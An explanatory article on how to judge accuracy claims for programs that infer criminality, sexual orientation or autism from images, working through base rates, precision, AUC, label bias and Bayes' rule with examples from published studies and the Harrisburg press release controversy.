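# Judging accuracy claims for predicting rare outcomes from images: base rates, validation design and false positives

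## What is predicted from images and how the predictions are scored

An image classifier is a computer program that sorts photographs into classes, such as pictures with and without a dog. Over the past decade, several research groups have trained classifiers on pictures of people to infer things that a picture does not plainly show, such as whether a man is a criminal, whether someone is gay, or whether a child is autistic. The researchers usually sum up the result in one percentage. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) combines the pair's original paper with a later reply to its critics. It reports that their best program distinguished ID photographs of men they had labelled criminals from those of other men with 89.51 percent accuracy.

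A program that identifies criminals from images might be reported as 90 percent accurate. That is not enough to work out how many of its flags would be wrong if the police ran it on a crowd, though many readers will assume one in ten. The figure leaves out how common criminals are in the crowd, and it combines two kinds of error: missing a criminal and flagging someone who is not one.

### From a photograph to a flag

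Researchers build a classifier from photographs that each carry a reference label, the record they take as the truth about the person, such as a conviction or a diagnosis. The program turns each photograph into a set of numbers, called features. Wu and Zhang's features included the positions of the eye corners, the mouth corners and the tip of the nose. They also trained a convolutional neural network, which learns its own features from the pixels, and it performed best of the four types of classifier they tried. Kosinski and Wang explain in *Author Note*, a commentary on their 2018 study of sexual orientation, that they used existing face-recognition software, which converts each face into numbers to find other pictures of the same person. They looked for differences in those numbers between gay and straight people.

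Training adjusts the program until the score it outputs tends to be high for people with the outcome (the thing to be predicted) and low for everyone else. Some programs express this score as a probability. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the program flags a person, because the photographs don't determine where it should be.

A program with enough adjustable parts can memorise its training photographs, so researchers test it on images they have set aside. In *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained their program on 85 percent of participants and tested it on the other 15 percent. They divided the data by participant, not by photograph. They had pictures of both eyes for nearly everyone, and if a child had one eye in each set, the program might have recognised the child instead of the condition.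 Wu and Zhang used ten-fold cross-validation, in which the collection is cut into ten parts and the program is trained on nine and tested on the tenth, rotating until every part has served as the test. They repeated this ten times with different random cuts and averaged the results.

They also retrained the program on the same photographs with random labels. Accuracy fell to 48 percent, about chance level, which is decent evidence that memorisation did not produce the original result. But the program could still have picked up quirks of the collection, because the photographs set aside for testing share them.

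### Four counts and the measures built on them

In an invented example, a classifier screens 100 people, 10 of whom have the outcome. It flags 9 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) | 18 |
| Not flagged | 1 (false negative) | 81 (true negatives) | 82 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

All the usual measures except the AUC, which needs a ranked list, come from dividing one of these counts by another.

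| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the screened population that has the outcome | 10/100 = 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the outcome whom the model flags | 9/10 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of people without the outcome whom the model flags | 9/90 = 10% |
| Specificity | One minus the false-positive rate | 81/90 = 90% |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who have the outcome | 9/18 = 50% |
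| Accuracy | Share of all cases classified correctly | (9 + 81)/100 = 90% |

This classifier is 90 percent accurate, but half of its flags are wrong. When being flagged can harm a person, as in predicting crime, each of the 9 false positives is a false accusation.

Readers most often confuse sensitivity with precision. Sensitivity is the 9 true positives divided by the number of people who have the outcome, while precision is the same 9 divided by the number of people flagged. Precision is the answer to the question about the crowd. The terms add to the confusion because computer scientists often call sensitivity "recall", and doctors call precision "positive predictive value".

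Accuracy is a weighted average of the two rates at which the model gets people right:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

When the outcome is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity. In the example, a program that flagged nobody would also be 90 percent accurate, since it would be right about the 90 people without the outcome and wrong about the 10 with it. Kosinski and Wang acknowledge that in their own subject, calling every man straight would be correct about 93 percent of the time, and they consider accuracy a very poor measure when one group is much larger than the other.

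Precision therefore depends heavily on the makeup of the test sample. If 50 of the 100 people in the example had the outcome, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would give 45 true positives and 5 false positives, and precision would rise from 50 to 90 percent with no change in the program. Kim and colleagues tested on a balanced sample of this kind, with equal numbers of autistic and non-autistic participants. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the precision at any base rate from the sensitivity and false-positive rate.

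### Ranked lists and the AUC

Sensitivity, precision and similar measures depend on the threshold. To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it.

If a model ranks five people from the highest score to the lowest, and only those in first and third place have the outcome, there are six possible pairs of one person with the outcome and one without. The person in first place outranks all three people without the outcome, and the person in third place outranks two of them. The model has therefore put five of the six pairs in the right order, which gives an AUC of 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

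The AUC is based on comparisons within pairs, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. This makes it useful for comparing models but easy to misread as accuracy. The best-known figure from the sexual orientation study, 91 percent for men, is an AUC. It means that when given one gay man and one straight man, the program gave the gay man the higher score 91 percent of the time. Outside a test, the program would not be given such pairs. Kosinski and Wang illustrate the difference with a classifier with an AUC of 0.91 that ranks 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. They give the number of gay men among the top 10, 30 and 100, and the other columns below are calculated from those counts.

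| Men flagged, from the top of the list | Gay men among them | Precision | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 13% | 0.1% | 93.8% |
| 30 | 23 | 77% | 33% | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| 100 | 47 | 47% | 67% | 5.7% | 92.4% |

The same AUC applies to every row. Lowering the threshold from the top 10 to the top 100 finds 38 more gay men and wrongly flags 52 more straight men. Accuracy barely changes, and in the last row it is below the 93 percent achieved by flagging nobody. Kosinski and Wang point out that 100 men drawn at random would include only 7 gay men, so the classifier improves on chance nearly sevenfold. They add that even a perfect classifier would produce 30 false positives in a list of 100, because there are only 70 gay men to find. Both points are correct and explain why they regard the result as a threat to privacy, but 53 of the 100 men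 on the classifier's list are straight.

### Visible properties, identities and hidden traits

Programs that process faces do different jobs, and checking them requires different evidence. News reports tend to call them all "facial recognition".

Some systems estimate a visible property, such as age or facial expression, from an image. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) explains that this can work because known features of the face, such as lines, are associated with age, and a person's age is the same in every country. The estimate can be checked against a birth certificate.

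Face "recognition" strictly means matching a face to a known identity. The program compares a new picture with stored ones and reports which of them, if any, show the same person. It can make serious mistakes, but each match is either right or wrong, and someone can usually check it against identity documents or fingerprints.

Inferring a hidden trait or a future act is the hardest of these tasks to check, because the answer isn't in the image and the tester has to rely on a record someone else made. These records vary in quality. An autism diagnosis follows published clinical criteria. For sexual orientation, the researchers used what people stated about themselves on a dating website, where, Kosinski and Wang argue, users have little reason to lie. The label "criminal" is harder to define. Bowyer and colleagues ask the reader to imagine five photographs of one person, taken before any thought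 of crime, after deciding to commit one, after committing it, during the prison sentence and after release, and to decide which should be labeled "criminal". Labeling all five assumes that some people are born criminals. Starting with the second assumes that the intention changes the face, starting with the third that the act does, and starting with the fourth that the conviction does. They conclude that no general algorithm for inferring criminality from a face is possible.

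That conclusion counts strongly against the idea of a criminal face, but it does not exclude a statistical link between appearance and conviction records. Such a link could arise, for example, if courts were harsher on some faces than on others, in which case a program that found it would be detecting a result of how courts treat people. Predictions of future crime are also harder to test, because no record exists yet when the program gives its score. The tester has to wait and follow both the people the program flagged and those it did not.

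### The main claims

Four studies of hidden traits have drawn most of the attention. Wu and Zhang's study of criminality used 1,856 photographs of Chinese men and reported 89.51 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.954. In their reply to critics, they strongly opposed any practical use of the method. A second criminality paper, published in 2020, reported 97 percent accuracy. Hashemi and Hall (2020) withdrew their paper in *Retraction Note* because they had not sought approval from their ethics committee, a reason unrelated to the method's merits.

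In their 2018 sexual orientation study in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, Wang and Kosinski reported 91 percent accuracy for men and 83 percent for women in telling which member of a pair was gay and which was heterosexual. Kim and colleagues used photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, from 958 children and adolescents. Their models separated autistic participants from the others with an AUC, sensitivity, specificity and accuracy of 1.00 each, a perfect score to two decimal places.

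The belief behind the studies of faces is much older than computers. Documents on physiognomy, the practice of reading character from the face, date back to Aristotle's time, according to Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* The article also says that Charles Darwin was nearly refused a place on the *Beagle* because its captain thought his nose showed a lack of determination. *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the university course Calling Bullshit, describes how the 19th-century Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso examined the jaws, foreheads, eyes and ears of hundreds of criminals and concluded that they were born criminals. Bowyer and colleagues note that later scholars rejected his work partly because he had no valid control groups. Psychologists have since tested how well ordinary people judge faces. In one early study that *Scientific American*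 describes, participants guessed men's sexual orientation correctly 58 percent of the time from pictures on dating sites, where chance was 50 percent, and 52 percent of the time from pictures that the men's friends had posted. Kosinski and Wang call physiognomy unscientific and racist, but hold that modern studies support its central claim, that the face shows character to some extent.

### The Harrisburg press release

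In early May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that two professors and a doctoral student who had been a New York police officer had written software to help law enforcement prevent crime. Improbable Research's *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be, a criminal* (2020) preserves the opening of the press release. The university first described the software as "capable of predicting whether someone is likely going to be a criminal", then wrote in the next sentence that it "can predict if someone is a criminal", with "80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias".

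Those are two different outcomes, one in the future and one in the present. Techdirt's *Harrisburg University Researchers Claim Their 'Unbiased' Facial Recognition Software Can Identify Potential Criminals* (2020) objected that the announcement also conflated predicting crime with matching faces to pictures of known criminals. The 80 percent figure is also hard to interpret without a base rate. In a group of 100 people with 10 criminals, a program with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity would correctly flag 8 people and wrongly flag 18. Its accuracy would be 80 percent, compared with 90 percent for a program that flagged nobody.

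After ridicule on Twitter, the university deleted the release. Nathaniel Ashby, one of the professors, told Vice that it would stay down until the team could draft a version that addressed the concerns (*University Deletes Press Release Promising 'Bias-Free' Criminal Detecting Algorithm*). In June an identical text appeared (VentureBeat, *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*), and more than 1,000 researchers and others signed an open letter asking the publisher Springer not to print the paper. They argued that arrest and court data reflect whom the police choose to arrest and how judges choose to rule, so software built on such data will repeat those choices (quoted in Vice, *Over 1000 AI experts condemn racist algorithms that claim to predict crime*). Springer replied that it had never accepted the paper. The series editor had rejected it on 16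 June, after peer review, and told the authors on 22 June.

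## Decide what counts as the outcome and how common it is

An accuracy figure measures how often a program agrees with its reference labels. If the labels record something other than the outcome, such as arrests instead of crimes, a program can agree with them nearly every time and still predict the outcome poorly. Anyone judging a claim therefore needs a definition of the outcome that includes a date before looking at the percentage. The Harrisburg press release mixed two outcomes and gave no such definition.

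### Five photographs of one person

Bowyer and colleagues show how hard it is to define "criminal" by asking the reader to imagine five photographs of one person, taken before any thought of crime (A), after deciding to commit one (B), after committing it (C), during the prison sentence (D) and after release (E). A developer training a program has to label each photograph as criminal or not.

| Photographs labelled "criminal" | What the developer has to believe |
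|---|---|
| A to E | Some people are born criminals, and their faces show it before they have done anything |
| B to E | Forming the intention changes the face |
| C to E | Committing the act changes the face |
| D and E | Being convicted changes the face |
| D only | Conviction changes the face, and release changes it back |

The first belief was Lombroso's and has no scientific standing today. Bowyer and colleagues know of nobody who argues for the last answers on the list.

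The label can be well defined without depending on any change in the face. "A court has convicted this man by this date" is a clear fact, and a developer might argue that the program only has to find a correlation with it. But under this definition, photograph C, taken after the crime, correctly counts as "non-criminal". The distance between the corners of the eyes is also the same in all five photographs, so a program that relies on such features will give them similar scores and will be wrong about some of them under every labelling except the first.

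Criminal labels also depend on laws that vary by jurisdiction and change over time. Bowyer and colleagues point out that marijuana use was illegal under US federal law when about fifteen states had decriminalised recreational use, so the label on a user's photograph would depend on which law the developer applied, and might change when a state changed its law. Marital rape became a crime in US states only between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, so a husband who raped his wife would be labelled differently before and after the change, even though his face was the same.

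### What the labels record

The two best-known criminality studies used different labels. Hashemi and Hall took their "criminals" from a collection of American mugshots. US police take a mugshot when they book someone after an arrest, whether or not a conviction follows. Bowyer and colleagues searched the collection's documentation for "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" and found none of these words. Wu and Zhang describe their 730 criminals as convicted, but the Chinese authorities had published 330 of the photographs as pictures of wanted suspects, some of whom may never have stood trial. The paper's breakdown by offence, 235 violent and 536 non-violent, adds up to 771 rather than 730. The photographs of the 1,126 "non-criminals" came from the internet, and Wu and Zhang describe no check of these people's records. They later conceded that treating a court conviction as the truth was "a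 serious oversight on our part".

Convictions also contain errors, because innocent people sometimes plead guilty. About 95 percent of US convictions come from plea deals. Bowyer and colleagues cite a report that 15 percent of the people later proved innocent had pleaded guilty. The share was 66 percent for drug crimes.

The larger gap is between arrests and offences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Averaged across the states, 73 percent of murders led to an arrest, compared with 63 percent of aggravated assaults, 35 percent of robberies and 29 percent of rapes. The true shares are probably lower, because the data leave out unreported crimes. Arrest rates also varied widely within a state.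 In Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults in Memphis and 54 percent of those in and around Nashville. If a program is trained on arrests, two people who committed the same offence may therefore be labelled differently because of where they committed it.

The gap can also differ between racial groups, in either direction. In the violent incidents, White offenders were arrested more often than Black offenders (56 versus 42 percent), largely because police forces with more Black offenders made fewer arrests overall. The pattern reverses for drugs. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

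Wang and Kosinski's study labelled people's sexual orientation by the sex of the partners they sought on a dating website. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object that researchers have long distinguished same-sex identity, desire and behaviour, which overlap only partly. The website label is closest to behaviour, and it covers only people who were willing to declare it. The study also left out bisexual people. Kosinski and Wang answer that this does not affect their finding about gay and straight people, which is a fair defence of that finding. But any crowd that a program screened would include bisexual people, and the published figures don't show how it would classify them.

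The reliability of an autism label depends on who supplied it. A child's photograph on an autism website is weaker evidence of autism than a clinician's diagnosis, because it shows only that someone chose to put the picture there.

### Selective labels

Often a case has a label only because of an earlier decision. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his time as a consultant to a lender. The company wanted to know whether a program could make better loan decisions than its staff. It had repayment records for every loan the staff had approved but none for the applications they had rejected, so it could not check the program's judgement on applicants the program would have accepted but the staff had turned down. Computer scientists have called this the selective labels problem since a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

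Bail decisions have the same problem. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one can observe whether that person would have failed to appear or committed another crime (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). Medical researchers call this verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. Doctors learn for certain who has a disease only among the patients they send for the definitive test.

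In the criminality studies the problem is harder to notice, because every case has a label. A man whose crime the police never discovered is labeled a non-criminal. If the program flags him, his result counts as a false positive.

Suppose that 100 men in a group of 1,000 have committed a crime and the police have caught 40 of them. A program flags 60 of the 100 offenders and 90 of the other 900 men. The researchers can see only the police records, so the results they measure depend on which offenders the program flags. If being caught is unrelated to what the program detects, it will flag about 24 of the 40 caught offenders and 36 of the 60 uncaught offenders. If the program has instead picked up something that also draws police attention, it might flag 36 of the caught offenders and only 24 of the uncaught ones.

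| | True values | Measured, flags unrelated to being caught | Measured, flags related to being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| True positives | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| False positives | 90 | 126 | 114 |
| Sensitivity | 60/100 = 60% | 24/40 = 60% | 36/40 = 90% |
| Precision | 60/150 = 40% | 24/150 = 16% | 36/150 = 24% |
| False-positive rate | 90/900 = 10% | 126/960 = 13% | 114/960 = 12% |

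In the middle column, the missing records make the program look worse than it is. Sensitivity is correct, but precision is too low because the test counts 36 real offenders as innocent. In the last column, the sensitivity of 90 percent is much too high, since the program still misses 40 of every 100 offenders.

Measured precision is too low in both cases, and Fogliato and colleagues prove in a 2020 paper that it can't be too high if everyone with a record committed a crime. Mugshots don't meet this condition, because innocent people can be arrested. If 40 of the 90 innocent men the program flags had an arrest on file, the test would count them as true positives. Measured precision in the last column would then rise to 76 out of 150, or 51 percent, although true precision is 40 percent. Measured precision is too high whenever the flagged innocent people with a record outnumber the flagged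 offenders without one.

The same pattern occurs in medicine. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a new test has a sensitivity of 80 percent and the reference test detects only half of the patients with the disease. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test's measured sensitivity is still 80 percent. The measured sensitivity rises to 96 percent if they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4.

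A reader who can guess the number of undetected offenders can at least work out how far the measured values might be off. Fogliato and colleagues derive the limits, again assuming that everyone with a record is guilty. With *h* undetected offenders:

- true precision lies between TP / flagged and (TP + *h*) / flagged
- true sensitivity lies between TP / (TP + FN + *h*) and (TP + *h*) / (TP + FN + *h*)

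Here TP and FN are the measured true positives and false negatives. For the last column of the table, with 36 true positives, 4 false negatives and 60 undetected offenders, precision could be from 24 to 64 percent and sensitivity from 36 to 96 percent. The sensitivity range includes the researchers' 90 percent, but also values low enough to make the program nearly useless.

### The reply that noisy labels still carry a signal

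Kosinski and Wang accept that some of their labels may be wrong, since some people on the dating website may have been bisexual or may have misstated their orientation, but they argue that correcting such errors would most likely raise the accuracy. Wu and Zhang go further, arguing that scientific methods can restore trust in the results whether the errors are random or systematic.

For random errors the argument is sound. Suppose that a share *a* of the people labelled gay are in fact straight, that a share *b* of those labelled straight are in fact gay, and that the mislabelled people are a random draw from their true group. Then:

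measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUC − 0.5)

Wrong labels lower the measured AUC. When one label in a pair is wrong, both people have the same orientation, so the program can order them only by chance. When both labels are wrong, the correct order is scored as an error. If 5 percent of the labels in each group were wrong, a measured AUC of 0.91 would correspond to a true AUC of about 0.96.

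Training can also work despite such errors. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) shows that when labels flip at a fixed rate within each class, training a program for the best AUC on the noisy labels is still training it for the best AUC on the true ones. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) reaches a similar result for a broad class of errors whose likelihood varies from case to case. These results concern what a program can learn from enough data, and they don't guarantee that its score on noisy test labels is too low.

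The argument fails when the program and the labels tend to be wrong about the same people. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss and tested it against labels that were wrong for 30 percent of cases, all of which the classifier also got wrong. The classifier scored fairly high on the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which a coin toss should score zero. Its measured accuracy would be 80 percent, because it agrees with the label on the half of cases it gets right and on the 30 percent where both are wrong.

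Foody warns that errors in the classifier and the labels are especially likely to coincide when both draw on the same thing, which can easily be a person's face. If police or courts are harsher on people with certain faces, more innocent people with those faces will acquire a record, and a program that flags them will appear to be right. Wu and Zhang reply that well-trained experts can strive to make legal decisions that do not depend on the appearance of the accused. But their experiments do not test whether appearance affects those decisions, which is the point in dispute.

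Self-presentation can do the same to a study of sexual orientation. Gelman and colleagues note that the people on the dating website identified as gay and wanted others to know it, and may have used their expressions in the photographs to communicate it. A gay man who hides his orientation is likely to state that he is looking for women and to choose a picture that fits. The program then classifies him as straight, and this error is counted as correct because it matches his label.

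Uneven policing creates a further problem when arrests are used to measure crime, and giving a program more information can make it worse. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) compare two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there, and so is less likely to commit another, but is more likely to be arrested again. A program that takes account of the neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better and may predict crimes worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this happens in models of a common form when, after accounting for the other information, the added information is linked to the label (here, arrest) in one direction and to the true outcome (crime) in the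 other. If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, extra information generally helps.

It is much harder to remove signs of poverty from a photograph than to leave the neighbourhood out of data from a form, because any such signs are in the same pixels as everything else. Wu and Zhang could not control for the socioeconomic status of the men in their pictures, and they speculate that their classifiers would have performed worse if they had.

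Further statistical analysis of the same photographs will rarely show whether the label errors are random or biased. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label bias "fundamentally unobservable" from observational data alone, because a real difference between groups and a biased record of them can look identical. Readers can instead check where the labels came from. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks those who publish health data to state who decided on the labels, how they produced them and whether a label stands in for something else. If a study of faces doesn't provide this information, readers have no basis for assuming that its label errors are random.

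### High accuracy with no true answer

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, October 2026) shows that a classifier can score well even when there is no correct answer. The study used 1,002 computer-generated faces to test two vision-language models, which work with both pictures and text, from Google and OpenAI. Both models consistently refused to say whether the person in a picture was gay or straight, and each refused more than 90 percent of the time to pick which of two people was more likely to be gay.

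The researchers then asked the models to redraw each face so that the person looked gay or straight, without adding flags, symbols or other people. Google's model almost always complied, while OpenAI's refused 17 to 30 percent of the requests, depending on the set of faces. Separate classifiers told the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones with 83 to 84 percent accuracy for Google's model and 87 to 88 percent for OpenAI's. As a control, the researchers tested whether the classifiers could separate two batches of pictures made with the same instruction, and accuracy stayed close to 50 percent. Cropping the pictures to the face made little difference. Accuracy fell to 72 percent among pictures with a similar, neutral expression, so the models had changed the expression as well as other features.

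Datta and colleagues repeated the test with faces redrawn to look as if the person did or did not have a criminal record. With their first wording, a classifier told the two groups of pictures from OpenAI's model apart with 97 percent accuracy, but the researchers found mugshot backgrounds and police booking placards in the pictures. After they prohibited these, accuracy was 86 percent for OpenAI's model and 77 percent for Google's. For Qwen, a model anyone can download and run, two wordings gave 54 and 61 percent, not far above chance. Qwen is a capable model, so if the pictures reflected some real criminal look, its pictures would probably show it too.

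The people in these pictures are invented and have no sexual orientation or criminal record, so the reference label is only a word in the researchers' instruction. The accuracy measures how consistently a model turns its associations with that word into a picture. The associations also appeared in text. When the researchers gave the models the redrawn pictures without the instruction and asked for a character sketch, the sketches of "gay" faces mentioned jobs in fashion and theatre more often. The study can't show whether photographs of real people contain information about orientation, because its main tests use no real people. It does show that a picture or description from such a model is no evidence about the person it depicts, and that a classifier can reach 88 percent accuracy by learning only a stereotype.

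### Choosing a base rate

Once the outcome is defined, its base rate depends on which people the system will screen and over what period. Foody cites studies of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, in which the share of patients with the disease ranged from 20 to 70 percent across subgroups. Similarly, if a retinal test for autism were used in a referral clinic, a much larger share of the children tested would be autistic than in an ordinary school. Half the participants in Kim and colleagues' study were autistic, which may not match either setting.

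In their reply to critics, Wu and Zhang use a base rate that probably covers a different period from their labels. The rate is 0.36 percent, which they call the crime rate in China without giving a source or year. They use it to calculate that a man flagged by their program has only a 4.39 percent chance of breaking the law. A crime rate is normally the number of offences recorded in one year divided by the whole population, including women and children. Their labels mark men between 18 and 55 who had come to the attention of the police or the courts at any time in their lives.

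The share of men ever convicted can be many times higher than an annual rate. If 0.36 percent of a group of men received a first conviction each year, about 7 percent would have one after twenty years, and Wu and Zhang's formula would give a precision of about 50 percent instead of 4.39 percent. The 7 percent is an illustration, not an estimate for China. An annual rate would be more suitable for predicting who will commit a crime in the coming year, provided it counted offenders rather than offences, since one person can commit many. But the formula would then need a different sensitivity, because Wu and Zhang measured theirs on men who were already convicted or wanted.

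For sexual orientation, the disagreement is about the definition. Gelman and colleagues assume that 4 percent of American adults identify as gay and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that everyone else is straight. Kosinski and Wang put the share of gay people at about 7 percent and do not say whether they mean identity, attraction or behaviour. In a crowd of 1,000 people, these figures give 40 and 70 gay people. A classifier that correctly labels 90 percent of each group would have a precision of 27 percent with the lower figure and 40 percent with the higher one. Neither figure measures what the dating website recorded, and including bisexual people in the positive class would raise both.

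The safest base rate counts the same thing as the reference label, among the people the system would screen. Where the label misses many cases, as arrests do, it helps to repeat the calculation with a higher rate that allows for the missed cases. In the example of the 1,000 men, this means using both 4 and 10 percent. If a claim looks acceptable at one rate but not the other, its accuracy figure is not enough to judge it by.

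## Turn the reported figure into correct and false accusations

A reader can use the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate to calculate how many people the program would flag in a large crowd. Wu and Zhang published all three numbers in the reply to their critics, where they used them to argue that the press had exaggerated what their program could do.

### Counting the men on the list

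Wu and Zhang put the sensitivity at 0.89, the false-positive rate at 0.07 and the base rate at 0.0036. At that base rate, a crowd of 100,000 men would include 360 criminals, and the program would flag 89 percent of them, or about 320. It would also flag 7 percent of the other 99,640 men, or about 6,975. Of the roughly 7,295 men flagged, 4.39 percent would be criminals. The program would make about 22 false accusations for every correct one and miss about 40 criminals.

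The false-positive rate looks small next to the sensitivity, but it applies to a group 277 times as large. Overlooking this is the base rate fallacy, and Wu and Zhang accuse a journalist of it for saying that a flagged man has a nine in ten chance of breaking the law. Their arithmetic is right, and the journalist's figure is badly wrong for the crowd, but it is roughly true of the photographs in the study, where 730 of the 1,856 men were labelled criminals. The same two rates would give about 650 correct flags and 79 false ones there, which is a precision of 89 percent.

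The 0.36 percent base rate is probably too low for labels that cover a man's whole past, so the table shows the counts per 100,000 men at other base rates.

| Base rate | Correct flags | False accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | 320 | 6,975 | 4.4% |
| 1% | 890 | 6,930 | 11% |
| 5% | 4,450 | 6,650 | 40% |
| 10% | 8,900 | 6,300 | 59% |
| 39% (as in the study) | about 35,000 | about 4,250 | 89% |

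Precision rises from 4 to 59 percent between the first row and the fourth, but the number of false accusations falls by only a tenth. Precision rises mainly because a higher base rate means more criminals are correctly accused. An innocent man has a 7 percent chance of being accused in every row.

For a collection of 730 criminals and 1,126 other men, the two rates imply an accuracy of 91.4 percent, but Wu and Zhang reported 89.51 percent. Lowering the sensitivity to match the reported accuracy reduces the precision in the crowd to 4.2 percent, while raising the false-positive rate instead reduces it to 3.1 percent. These corrections are small, and they would hardly matter if the program had learned to tell apart two sources of photographs rather than criminals and other men.

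Working with counts of people reduces mistakes. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 24 percent of participants solved such problems when given counts, compared with 4 percent when given probabilities. In a 2025 trial with 329 medical and psychology students, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 36.2 percent worked out the precision correctly from counts and 21.6 percent from odds. Most people got it wrong in every format, so a precision quoted in a news story or a sales brochure is worth recalculating.

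### Bayes' rule

Dividing each count by the size of the crowd turns the same calculation into a formula, Bayes' rule:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of the crowd that the program flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags, correctly or not. Wu and Zhang's numbers give 0.0032 / (0.0032 + 0.0697), which is again 4.39 percent.

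Gelman and colleagues apply the rule to sexual orientation, using their base rate of 4 percent. Among 1,000 people, a classifier that labels 90 percent of each group correctly would flag 36 of the 40 gay people as gay, along with 96 of the 960 straight people, which gives the precision of 27 percent. It would label 13.2 percent of the population gay, more than three times the true share. Gelman and colleagues remark that this might not seem odd to anyone, because people tend to overestimate the size of small groups.

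*Quest for autism biomarkers faces steep statistical challenges* (Brock and Brock, 2016) describes a hypothetical autism test with a precision of 81 percent in a typical study, where half of the participants are autistic. If the test were used on all US schoolchildren, of whom about 1 in 68 were estimated at the time to have a diagnosis, its precision would be 6 percent.

Some researchers now make this correction themselves. *ASD-FEAT* (2026) studied autism screening from videos of infants in two groups of children, of whom 7.5 and 14.7 percent were autistic, compared with about 3.2 percent of US children. *ASD-FEAT* calls the precision measured in these groups optimistic and recalculates it with Bayes' rule. One measure, based on looking at faces, had a sensitivity of 75.6 percent, a specificity of 80 percent and a precision of 40.4 percent. At a base rate of 3.2 percent, its precision would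 be 11 percent.

The correction works only if sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same when the population changes, and they may not. In Brock and Brock's example of a genetic test for autism, a clinic could raise the base rate by testing only children with an autistic older sibling. But the non-autistic children in that group may share many of their sibling's genetic variants, so the false-positive rate would rise too, and researchers would have to measure it again in the new group.

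Critics of these programs can also underestimate the number of false accusations. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates how many people crime prediction would misclassify by assuming that accuracy, precision and sensitivity all have the same value. At 90 percent, this assumption yields one false positive for every ten criminals, however many innocent people the program screens. In a city of a million people with 10,000 criminals, that would be 1,000 false accusations. A program that correctly classified 90 percent of criminals and 90 percent of everyone else would make 99,000. The paper warns that the true number could be much higher if its assumption is wrong, and the assumption is nearly always wrong for rare outcomes.

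### The same rule in odds

Bayes' rule is simpler in odds, which compare the number of people who have the outcome with the number who don't. A base rate of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives:

odds that a flag is correct = prior odds × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

The prior odds are the base rate written as odds. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the program is to flag a person with the outcome than a person without it. For Wu and Zhang's program it is 0.89 / 0.07, or 12.7. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 277 by 12.7 gives odds of about 1 to 22, so about one flag in 23 is correct.

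This form is useful because the prior odds depend only on who is in the crowd, while the likelihood ratio depends on the program and its threshold. *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues, 2023) uses it to judge genetic tests for common diseases. A typical genetic score for heart disease flags 12 percent of the people who will develop it and 5 percent of those who won't, so the likelihood ratio is 2.4. At age 50 the odds of developing the disease within ten years are 1 to 19, and a positive result raises them to about 1 to 8.

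When precision is low, it almost equals the odds, so it can be roughly checked without a calculator. Multiplying Wu and Zhang's base rate of 0.36 percent by 12.7 gives 4.6 percent, close to the exact 4.39 percent. The shortcut also shows why precision falls towards zero as an outcome becomes rarer, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) derives for any program with fixed error rates.

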